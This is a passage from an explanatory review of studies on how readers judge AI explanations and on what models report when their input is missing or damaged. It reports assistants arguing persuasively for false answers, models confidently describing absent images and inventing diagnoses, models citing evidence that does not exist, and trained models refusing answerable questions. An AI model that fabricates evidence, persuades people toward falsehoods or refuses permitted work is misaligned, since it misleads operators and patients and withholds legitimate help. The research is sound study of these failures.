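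A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader told that the passage rules out option C can check the passage. She may even notice from a bad argument why a wrong answer fails. A RAVEN explanation describes shapes in words, so the reader has to turn the words back into a picture to check it. Probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

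Checking can't be the whole reason, since the expert explanations were also in plain language and helped much less. The two experiments also differed in their models, explanations and probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences.

Experiments with mazes isolate the effort of checking more cleanly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Across five studies with 731 participants, they varied the difficulty of the maze, the effort needed to check the explanation and the reward for a right answer. In easy mazes, an explanation made little difference because people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, people accepted a wrong exit less often when they had an explanation that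 was easy to check. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

Koch draws a similar lesson from work by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations can improve people's judgement of what they know and what they should delegate. This happened when the explanations showed how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. An explanation that only justifies the model's answer doesn't show that difference.

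By this standard, the engineer can easily check only one sentence in the pump paragraph, the one about the alarm sounding. She would need a sample and a laboratory to check the lubricant, and would have to take the pump apart to check the outer race. If the report had included the time of the alarm and the rate of false alarms from the maintenance records, she could have looked both up in a minute.

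### Wording that carries the uncertainty

Prose can also express doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence in each answer, both of their gaps narrowed. Readers estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The wording had become evidence about each answer because it now depended on the model's confidence, which varied with whether the answer was right.

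How well hedging works depends on how accurately the model can detect its own mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept statements by an AI partner. When the researchers used the correct answers to hedge all of the partner's incorrect statements and no others, acceptance of the incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%. The partner also sounded much less confident.

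When hedging was imperfect, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong statements. Readers accepted 41% of the wrong statements that were hedged, compared with 57% without hedging, a difference that could be due to chance. When correct statements were hedged by mistake, readers' acceptance of them fell from 87% to 49%.

If these figures are accurate, the benefit and harm of hedging nearly cancel out. Of every 100 hedges, 69 would mark wrong statements and lead people to accept about 11 fewer errors. The other 31 would mark correct statements and lead people to accept about 11 fewer of those. A company that asks its model to "express uncertainty where appropriate" could therefore make every report sound more careful without improving maintenance decisions. It would first need to check whether the hedges appear more often in reports that turn out to be wrong, and by how much.

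### What readers learn from a track record

Operators read more than one report, so they might learn from experience how far to trust a model. Several studies of human advisers suggest that people can sometimes learn this even when nobody tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in conversations with language models.

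Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether participants changed their answer.

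In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation. The assistant won the fifth argument 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the assistant's record made little difference: the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

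Those rates overstate how persuasive the assistants were, because participants had been unsure about the fifth question, and unsure people often change their minds anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment removed this problem by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned 420 participants to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or just see a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows the share who gave up their correct answer.

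| Assistant's first four answers | Feedback | After a conversation | After a one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

When people got feedback, they relied far more on the assistant with the good record. When they didn't, the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive, though the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In every row, the talking assistant was more persuasive than the bare message.

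The participants in the top row had seen the assistant get four questions right, and two thirds of them were then persuaded by it to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback had taught them how reliable the assistant was in general, but not how to recognise a false argument.

This may explain why feedback wasn't enough to help the participants in Marusich and colleagues' study, who also learned the right answer after every judgement. The AI was right about 70% of the time throughout. Someone who learns that figure knows how often to expect an error, but still has to work out which predictions are wrong, and every prediction comes with a fluent explanation.

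People could sometimes spot a false argument. Jones and colleagues pooled suitable trials from all four experiments and estimated that arguing for the truth gave the assistants almost no advantage when participants started out 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they started out 90% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were confident and correct, who became harder to mislead. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. The result fits the findings on checkable explanations, since someone who knows the subject can check the argument against what they know.

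Some false claims were also hard for the assistants to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day 10 size. The answer is day 9, and assistants told to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, they never conceded. A false story about last month's lubricant is more like those 11 questions than the sourdough one, because no simple calculation exposes it.

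The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave participants feedback throughout. GPT-5 secured agreement in 83% of all conversations and the human advisers in 65%. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped the human advisers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may have given the human advisers less credit for right answers because the advisers could not give convincing reasons for them. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

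These assistants were trying to persuade, which a monitoring model normally isn't, so the experiments suggest how far a confident false report could mislead someone rather than how far an ordinary one does. The result about feedback depends less on whether the assistant was trying to persuade, because participants who didn't learn what was true had no good way to discover that their assistant was unreliable, whatever the reason for its errors.

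### From laboratory participants to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, working on puzzles and short questions. With random assignment, the experiments can show that a kind of explanation caused a change in belief, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a control room or a hospital ward.

Trained operators could be harder to mislead than the experiments' participants. They know the equipment and may have other instruments, so they have more to check an explanation against, and a wrong decision has worse consequences for them than losing a few dollars of bonus. The researchers also fixed the AI's error rate, at 40% in the comparison of explanations with probabilities, and operators may react differently to a system that is wrong once in fifty reports.

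In terms of feedback, however, an engineer is closer to the participants who got none than to those who learned the answer within minutes. She may not learn for months whether the bearing was worn, and she may never learn if someone replaces it and throws the old one away without inspecting it. If the pump runs well afterwards, that seems to confirm the report even if the old bearing was healthy.

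Evidence from the workplace is more limited. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues that asked 319 people about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who trusted the AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported putting in more. These are correlations between self-reports, so they don't show that trusting the AI reduced effort.

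In a randomized study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard AI model's predictions, or by 4.4 points when they also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray showing what had influenced the prediction. The study did not test written explanations.

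Some cases came instead with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose a condition in older patients. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when the heat maps accompanied them. The heat maps could have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but they did not reliably protect the clinicians from its errors. These clinicians read X-rays as part of their work, but a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the prediction, and they still had to infer why. A written rationale might have made the bias easier to notice, or given a medical reason for the wrong diagnosis.

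## Experiments on models: what they report when the input is missing or damaged

Readers can't easily tell from the finished report alone which sentences depend on the data, but someone who can run the model can test this by removing an input. For example, she can delete the alarm reading from the prompt, keep the question about pump 4, and run the model again. If the model still reports damage to the outer race, that claim did not depend on the alarm reading.

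A single pair of runs can mislead, because a model may name the right fault from the data in one run and by luck in the other. Comparing runs over many pumps is more informative. If the model is equally likely to write a given report whatever the alarm reads, that report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The test shows less when the account does change, because the input influenced the text but the model may still have misread it.

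Most of these experiments use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, because researchers can remove the image without changing the wording of the question. Answering a question about an X-ray is often a small state estimation problem in which the X-ray is the observation.

### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

The Stanford study *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received. It distinguishes mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to a real input.

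Phantom-0 measures how often this happens, using 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to number plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Each question asks about an image, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, but no image comes with it. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages.

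The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in evaluations. With this instruction, most models confidently described absent images 90 to 100% of the time, probably because it implies that there is an image.

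The models invented specific details. When asked to look for a stroke on a brain scan, Gemini-3-Pro reported a large bright area in the left hemisphere and named the artery involved. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each giving the correct textbook features for the tissue it named. Gemini-3-Pro also reported exactly 98 people in a crowd.

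The automatic check looked only for an admission that the image was missing, so it could have counted vague answers as mirages even if they described nothing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the same check with human labels. The check counted too many mirages when the model had received the wrong image, but agreed well with the human labels when the image was blank. Phantom-0 contains no wrong images, so this weakness probably matters little there. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in 14 vision-language models, with mirage rates of 57 to 75% on a test that included unrelated and blank images.

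Asadi and colleagues ran their tests through developer interfaces. The consumer chat products flagged a missing image more often, but they produced mirages at similar rates when the prompt contained the words "Number of attachments: 1". Software that assembles prompts automatically could easily add such a line after an upload fails.

To study what the models invent, the researchers used a similar line, telling Gemini-3-Pro that one image was attached when none was. They asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, and repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma, which call for urgent treatment, came up often.

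These runs show what the model writes when it receives only the question. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could get a report of melanoma that looks no different from a report on a real photograph. The runs can't show how often a failed upload would produce a diagnosis, because the prompt falsely claimed an attachment.

### Right answers without the image

An account that ignores the input can still be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard image and video benchmarks, once with the images and once without. They defined the mirage score as

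mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, which gives a mirage score of 71%.

It is harder to accept the paper's claim that images always added less to a model's accuracy than the model scored without them. By the paper's own counts, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points, more than its score without them. These counts may come from a different run, but the paper doesn't reconcile them with its claim.

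A model with a high mirage score may still use images when it has them, and answer from the wording of the question when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

Chance also raises the mirage score. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so if a model scores 75% with images, guessing would give a mirage score of 67%. A model can do better than chance without the image because exam questions often include the patient's age and symptoms, some wrong options are implausible, and some diseases are common. The models may also have seen the test questions in training, since most benchmarks are public, and Gemini-3-Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark.

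To see how far such cues can go, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Although it could not process images, it beat every frontier model on a held-out test and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

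The small model had learned how this set of questions was put together, which the radiologists had no chance to do. Its result shows that a system that has never processed an X-ray can score high on ReXVQA and give a convincing explanation, but doesn't suggest that the model could diagnose anyone. A benchmark of pump reports would have the same defect if 90% of its cases were bearing faults, because a model could score 90% by always answering "bearing".

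A further experiment suggests that models use more than obvious clues. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did better without this instruction in 23 subject categories, worse in five and equally well in two. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists, and picks up patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. The result fits that explanation, but the instruction could also have made the model more cautious or changed how it reasoned, and they did not examine the mechanism directly.

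The drop matters for benchmark designers, who often ask a model to guess without the image and delete the questions it gets right. If open guessing understates what a model can do from text, that procedure leaves in many questions the model could answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly when given no images and not told to guess. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of the remaining 240 questions correctly.

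Many of the deleted questions may have been sound. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, so B-Clean would remove about half of a perfect benchmark. The 15.4% is also below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the remaining questions are unusually hard or misleading as well as dependent on images. Ahmed and colleagues make the same criticism using five models. At least one model was right without the image on 61% of multiple-choice questions, but random guessing would have given 70%. On open-ended questions, where random guesses are rarely right, the figure was 17.5%.

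Images matter much more for some tasks than for others. In the same comparison, they added only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on expert medical questions but 77 points on questions about scanned documents. The answer to a document question is something like an invoice number, which nobody can work out from the question alone.

### Newer and larger models

Three of the five models in that comparison, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were newer than those in the Stanford study. Without images, the five models gave a substantive answer to 86% of the microscopy questions on average, but to 33% of questions about text in photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered least often without images in the domains where images helped it most, which is what a careful system should do. But these domains also tend to use open-ended questions, and the pattern across models largely disappeared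 among questions of the same format.

The result for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret. The model returned no text for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them, possibly because the researchers set a low limit on output length. An empty response is safer than an invented diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the model noticed the missing image.

Mirage rates show no clear trend across model generations. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that the rate fell with size within the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion. None of these studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026, so their rates may not apply to those models.

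### Damaged images

A damaged image is a harder case than a missing one, because some of the information survives and answering may still be reasonable. In tests reported in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), researchers added noise or blur in steps to images that MedGemma, a Google medical model, had originally classified correctly. They then measured how often the model still answered at what they call the breaking threshold.

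On 256 retinal photographs, how often MedGemma answered depended heavily on the type of damage. With noise, it still answered in 64.8% of cases at the threshold and was wrong in 37.9%. With blur, it answered in 16.0% and was wrong in 8.6%. On photographs of skin lesions, it almost never declined to answer, whatever the damage.

These rates depend on an uncertainty cut-off that the researchers chose. Across the cut-offs they tried, the rate for blurred retinal photographs ranged from 16.0% to 92.6%, and the difference between noise and blur also varied. The skin-lesion result is the firmest because it stayed at 100% throughout. Anyone who relies on a model to decline poor images would have to test it on each kind of image and each kind of damage that occurs in practice.

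### Signs inside the model

Removing an image can't settle whether a model used the image when it was there. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the input.

They couldn't directly tell which responses didn't depend on the image, so they used a rule of thumb. If a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labelled the response "mirage-like". If it said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled its response with the image "non-mirage-like". They also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs where the label changed but the image and the meaning stayed the same. These pairs stop a classifier from succeeding just by recognising the topic.

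They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations. On radiology questions, linear probes were right 75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time, respectively. The activations therefore seem to contain some information, beyond what appears in the text, about whether the answer depends on the image. On the three question sets combined, the probe for the Qwen model was right only 61% of the time.

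Another probe used the difference between the activations with the image and those without it, and was right 96 to 97% of the time on the radiology questions. But the researchers created the labels by comparing responses with and without the image, so a probe that also compares the two conditions may largely be detecting how they made the labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording alone and one in which it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They point out that 98% of the mirage-like radiology cases involved questions that seemed to need an image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on a set of expert medical questions. If the two kinds leave different traces, a probe would have more trouble detecting a mixture, which could explain why the radiology questions gave the best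 results.

But when they trained probes separately on questions that seemed to need an image and questions that didn't, accuracy did not improve. They reply that a model may need an image for different questions than a person does. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational. Testing it would require changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

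### Filling in the likeliest image

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both kinds. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Standard training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The best possible model that ignores images does worse on this measure than the best possible model that uses them by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

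H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. If 95% of the fracture questions in the training data have the answer "yes", the uncertainty is only 0.29 bits per question, and learning to read the X-rays can't improve the score by more than that. If the answers are evenly divided, the gain can be as much as 1 bit. Training on predictable questions therefore does little to reward reading the images.

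Their second point concerns missing images. If every question in training comes with its proper image, the training score doesn't depend on what the model does when there is none. Something has to determine its behaviour, and Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that usually go with such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

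The sum runs over possible images, so when one kind of image is much more probable than the rest, the result is close to an answer about that kind. On this account, a question about a mole leads to an answer about the most likely photograph of a mole. People tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so that photograph shows disease, which would explain why the answers lean towards melanoma.

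The first argument is a theorem about ideal models, but the second rests on an assumption about how real models behave. Gemini-3-Pro gave a range of diagnoses in 200 runs, which fits a spread of likely images better than a single most likely one. Still, the account also fits the pump paragraph. Engineers write reports mostly when something has gone wrong, so a model with no vibration data may well produce a report about a worn bearing.

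### Training models to decline

If training never covers missing images, an obvious remedy is to add examples of them. Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 3,000 questions with four images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and one of a different kind. The model learned to answer in the first case and decline in the other three. Before this stage, they trained the part of the model that passes on visual information, teaching it to match questions with the right images.

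They applied the method to ten open models, some several times with different random seeds, and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The share of blank and wrong images that the models treated as valid evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a benchmark the models had not trained on, one model's rate fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

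| Image shown with the question | What is counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Different kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Failures to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training nearly eliminated mirages on blank images. The model still had difficulty with a wrong image of the right kind, because it has to notice that this particular X-ray doesn't show what the question describes. People found these cases hard too, and two human judges disagreed on about a third of them. The equivalent in a factory is a normal-looking vibration recording from pump 5 filed under pump 4.

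The training also makes the model refuse some questions it could answer. If one upload in 100 fails and produces a blank image, then for every 100 requests the training prevents about 0.7 invented answers and adds about 12 needless refusals. A hospital might accept roughly 16 extra refusals for each false report avoided if a person can quickly take over the refused cases, but staff who see that many refusals may start to ignore them.

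The share of questions with correct images that the model failed to answer also varied between training runs, from 3.5 to 25% across the four Qwen runs. The worst case was one run of InternVL3-8B, which reduced mirages to 2.9% but refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. After training, adjusting the model's tendency to decline can reduce the refusals, though some mirages return. Telling the untrained Qwen model to abstain when the image was inadequate gave a mirage rate of 7.0%, but the model then refused 38% of valid images.

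Experiments that varied the training support part of the explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with correct images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images, but the rate for wrong images was still 92%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77%. The model seems to learn to decline the kinds of faulty input it was trained on, with limited transfer to other kinds, so a new kind of fault could bring the problem back.

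The first training stage has weaker support. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one way of comparing right and wrong images rules out models that ignore images, but when they trained a model that way, the mirage rate hardly changed. They ended up using a different comparison, for which they have no such proof. In a test on one Qwen run, leaving out the first stage gave almost the same mirage rate (6.1% instead of 6.0%) and fewer needless refusals (22% instead of 29%).

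An automated judge produced most of these figures, and it tends to overcount. In one Qwen run, the rate fell from 45% before training to 14% after by the judge's count, and from 39% to 12% by human labels on a smaller sample, which is a large improvement on either measure.

### Damaged evidence in a pipeline

Monitoring systems often pass text from one model call to the next, so damage to the evidence can reach later stages unnoticed. Rahman (2026) studied this in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, using the language model GLM-5.2 and 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. Each case came in four versions: intact, compressed so that details were lost, with parts missing, and with conflicting material added. For each version, the model made a decision, audited it, and then handled any escalation, for 720 calls in total.

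At each stage, Rahman measured whether the output was well formed, meaning that another program could read it and find all the required fields. Rahman also measured "stage success", which was supposed to reflect whether the evidence could support the task. With damaged evidence, the share of well-formed outputs rose by between 0.07 and 0.37, while the success rate fell from between 0.42 and 0.52 to zero in all nine combinations of damage and stage.

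The fall to zero follows from Rahman's definition of success, which required an output to be well formed and the model itself to give a positive judgement of validity. The model gave that judgement in all 85 well-formed outputs based on intact evidence and in none of the 385 based on damaged evidence.

Once the evidence was damaged, a model could succeed only by giving a positive judgement anyway. If too much was missing to support one, a negative judgement was the right response, but the scoring counted it as a failure, so a perfectly careful model would also have scored zero. As an estimate of whether the evidence was intact, the model's judgement was correct in all 470 well-formed outputs.

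Similarly, all 141 well-formed audit outputs on damaged cases reported damage, although six also carried a marker of false assurance. None of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs recorded a recovery, but the experiment did not test whether retrieving the missing evidence or involving a person would have helped.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently from the models that described absent images. One possible reason is that the pipeline required an explicit judgement of validity, whereas the Phantom-0 questions implied that an image was present. Rahman did not release the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether they hinted at the damage. The study also consists of one run of one model, and no human reviewed the judgements.

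The result about format does not depend on the success criterion. At the decision stage, 51% of outputs were well formed when the evidence was intact and 85% when it had been compressed. A well-formed output was therefore evidence of compression, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 relative to intact evidence. When parts of the evidence were missing, the rise could be due to chance at every stage. The low rate for intact evidence also left unusual room for improvement. Still, a program that accepted every well-formed output in this pipeline would have let through a larger share of the compressed cases than of the intact ones.

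## Benchmarks: diagnosing real systems from logs and measurements

Removing an input can show whether a report depends on the data. To find out whether the model reads the data correctly, researchers need cases where they know the true state. Cloud service failures are a good source because engineers usually look for the cause afterwards. Researchers can also break a test system on purpose and record what they broke.

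In root cause analysis, the state to infer is which component of a system caused a problem and what kind of fault it had. This can be hard because symptoms often appear far from their origin. When an online shop slows down, for example, dozens of its components may raise alerts. The observations are mainly logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (numbers sampled at regular intervals, such as memory use) and traces (records of a single request's route through the system).

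### Reasoning failures in 48,000 runs

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 300 faults in two test services. The services were MicroSS, with 24 components and five kinds of fault, and Online Boutique, with 60 components and 15 kinds. The researchers turned the raw data into alerts and built a graph of how the components connect. For each fault, a model gave three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a kind of fault, the path along which it spread and a written justification. In some runs the model received everything at once, and in others it looked up components step by step with software tools. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

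Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters performed best. Its first hypothesis had the right component and fault in up to 31% of runs on MicroSS and 3.5% on Online Boutique. Random guessing would score about 2% and 0.1%, so the model was getting some useful information from the alerts, but most of its first hypotheses were wrong.

How often a model's hypotheses fitted the system's layout was a poor guide to how accurate the model was. When they used tools step by step on MicroSS, Llama 3.3 and the smaller Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) were each right 27% of the time. The route in the first hypothesis existed in the system's graph 62% of the time for Llama and 1% of the time for Qwen. On Online Boutique, the tools raised Llama's share of valid routes from 10% to 54%, while its correct diagnoses stayed below 1%, so an engineer who checked only whether the route existed would have accepted many wrong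 diagnoses. These averages don't show whether, within one model's output, hypotheses with valid routes were right more often than the others.

In runs without metrics, models were worse at finding the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points, so they had been using the metrics. Removing traces often increased the share of correct diagnoses, by as much as 6 or 7 points. More data wouldn't hurt an ideal reasoner, because it could ignore what it didn't need. Riddell and colleagues observed that the models focused on the calls between services shown in the traces and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on.

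To study the reasoning itself, the researchers read 170 outputs and drew up a list of 16 failures, in three groups.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Citing evidence that doesn't exist; placing a cause after its effect; claiming a causal link that nothing supports; relying on evidence too weak for the claim; fixing on one hypothesis early; invalid inference; self-contradiction |
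| Specific to diagnosis | Misreading what a metric means; blaming the component that reported a symptom; blaming one copy of a service when the evidence doesn't single it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Procedural | Keeping a claim after contrary evidence arrives; treating imagined tool output as real; excessive speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 runs. It found an average of 4.6 per run when the model received everything at once, and 4.8 and 5.1 with the two tool-based methods. On average, the most common were general failures in arguing for a single hypothesis, such as invented alerts and unsupported causal links. Arithmetic errors were rare. Procedural failures varied most between models and were far more frequent in Llama 3.2 and the two Qwen models when they used tools.

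Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis: settling on one hypothesis early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim after contrary evidence. When one of them was present, the rate of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. Two of the four are close to the early commitment that Chattopadhayay and Halder expect from models that keep a transcript instead of probabilities.

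These associations may not be causal, because a difficult fault could cause both the repetition and the wrong answer. GPT-5 was also given the correct answer as context and instructed not to mark a failure merely because the model was wrong. If it sometimes did so anyway, the true association is weaker than the measured one. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the marked runs and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

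Oddly, the scoring also marked runs correct more often when the model relied on weak evidence or blamed the component that reported the symptom. A run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as flawed if any of them showed a reasoning failure. A model confident of one cause still had to supply two more, which could be poor guesses. Runs with excessive speculation were correct more often under one tool-based method and far less often under the other, where 81% of them also hit a step limit or had a planning error.

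### The symptom, followed by an invented cause

Other benchmarks give the model a written description of the incident instead of alerts. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the remedy, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models to work out the cause and the remedy.

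According to one report, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours on 18 July 2022, though they could still create cases. A configuration change in a load balancer, the software that distributes incoming requests among servers, had made the file upload service inaccessible. Engineers switched off attachments and reversed the change.

The model answered that file uploads had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". The first half repeats the symptom from the summary. The second half names three places where almost any upload problem could start, but not the load balancer. An engineer who followed this answer would search the upload software and its database for a fault that lay in how requests reached them.

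The summary mentioned neither the load balancer nor any configuration change, so no model could have determined the cause from it. A careful answer would have listed several possible causes with probabilities, or asked what engineers had changed that morning. Models were rarely this cautious. The researchers examined 375 predictions from three models by hand and found only 16 in which a model declined to name a cause. They judged 99 correct (26.4%), but only seven of those matched the true cause precisely. Of the other 260, they attributed 84 to invented facts and 73 to faulty reasoning, and could not assign a specific error to 103.

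### Why word-overlap scores reward the wrong answer

Tran and colleagues report that the file-upload answer received high scores from automatic measures, which compare a prediction's wording with that of the reference answer. One of these, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its simplest form,

score = 2 × length of the shared series / total number of words in both texts

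In an invented example, the reference answer for a pump incident is "The alarm sounded due to a loose sensor cable". One model outputs "The alarm sounded due to a worn bearing", and another outputs "Someone left the sensor cable loose".

| Answer | Words in the shared series | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounded due to a worn bearing | 6 | 12/17 = 71% |
| Someone left the sensor cable loose | 3 | 6/15 = 40% |

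The first answer is wrong but scores much higher because it repeats the symptom and the sentence pattern. Incident reports often state root causes as "A due to B", where A is what customers noticed and B is the cause. A model can take A from the summary and get most of the score without identifying B.

Metrics that compare meaning have a similar weakness. BERTScore compares words using another language model's numerical representations of them, so synonyms count as similar. In the root-cause tests, each model's average BERTScore for its top-ranked answers was between 77 and 82 out of 100 for all five providers. The hand check of three of the stronger models found that about one in four answers was right, so a score of 80 does not mean that a model was right 80% of the time.

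### Evidence that was present but misread

A diagnosis can be wrong because the data don't contain the answer or because the model misread them. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of error in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, using OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 faults in three systems. The model gets half an hour of data, which can run to 2 gigabytes, and has to name the faulty component, the cause, the time the fault began, or some combination of these. In their set-up, a program extracted the abnormal readings and GPT-5.2 then reasoned over them. GPT-5.2 got full marks on 12 of 70 faults in one deployment of an online shop.

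A second GPT-5.2 agent then received the correct answers and looked for a chain of evidence leading to each one. It classed an error as a "Reasoning Gap" if it found a chain that the first agent had failed to follow, and as "Data Ambiguity" if it found none.

| What the model had to name | Correct | Evidence present but misread | No grounded chain found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 47.1% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
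| Cause | 22.9% | 65.7% | 11.4% |
| Start time | 44.3% | 54.3% | 1.4% |

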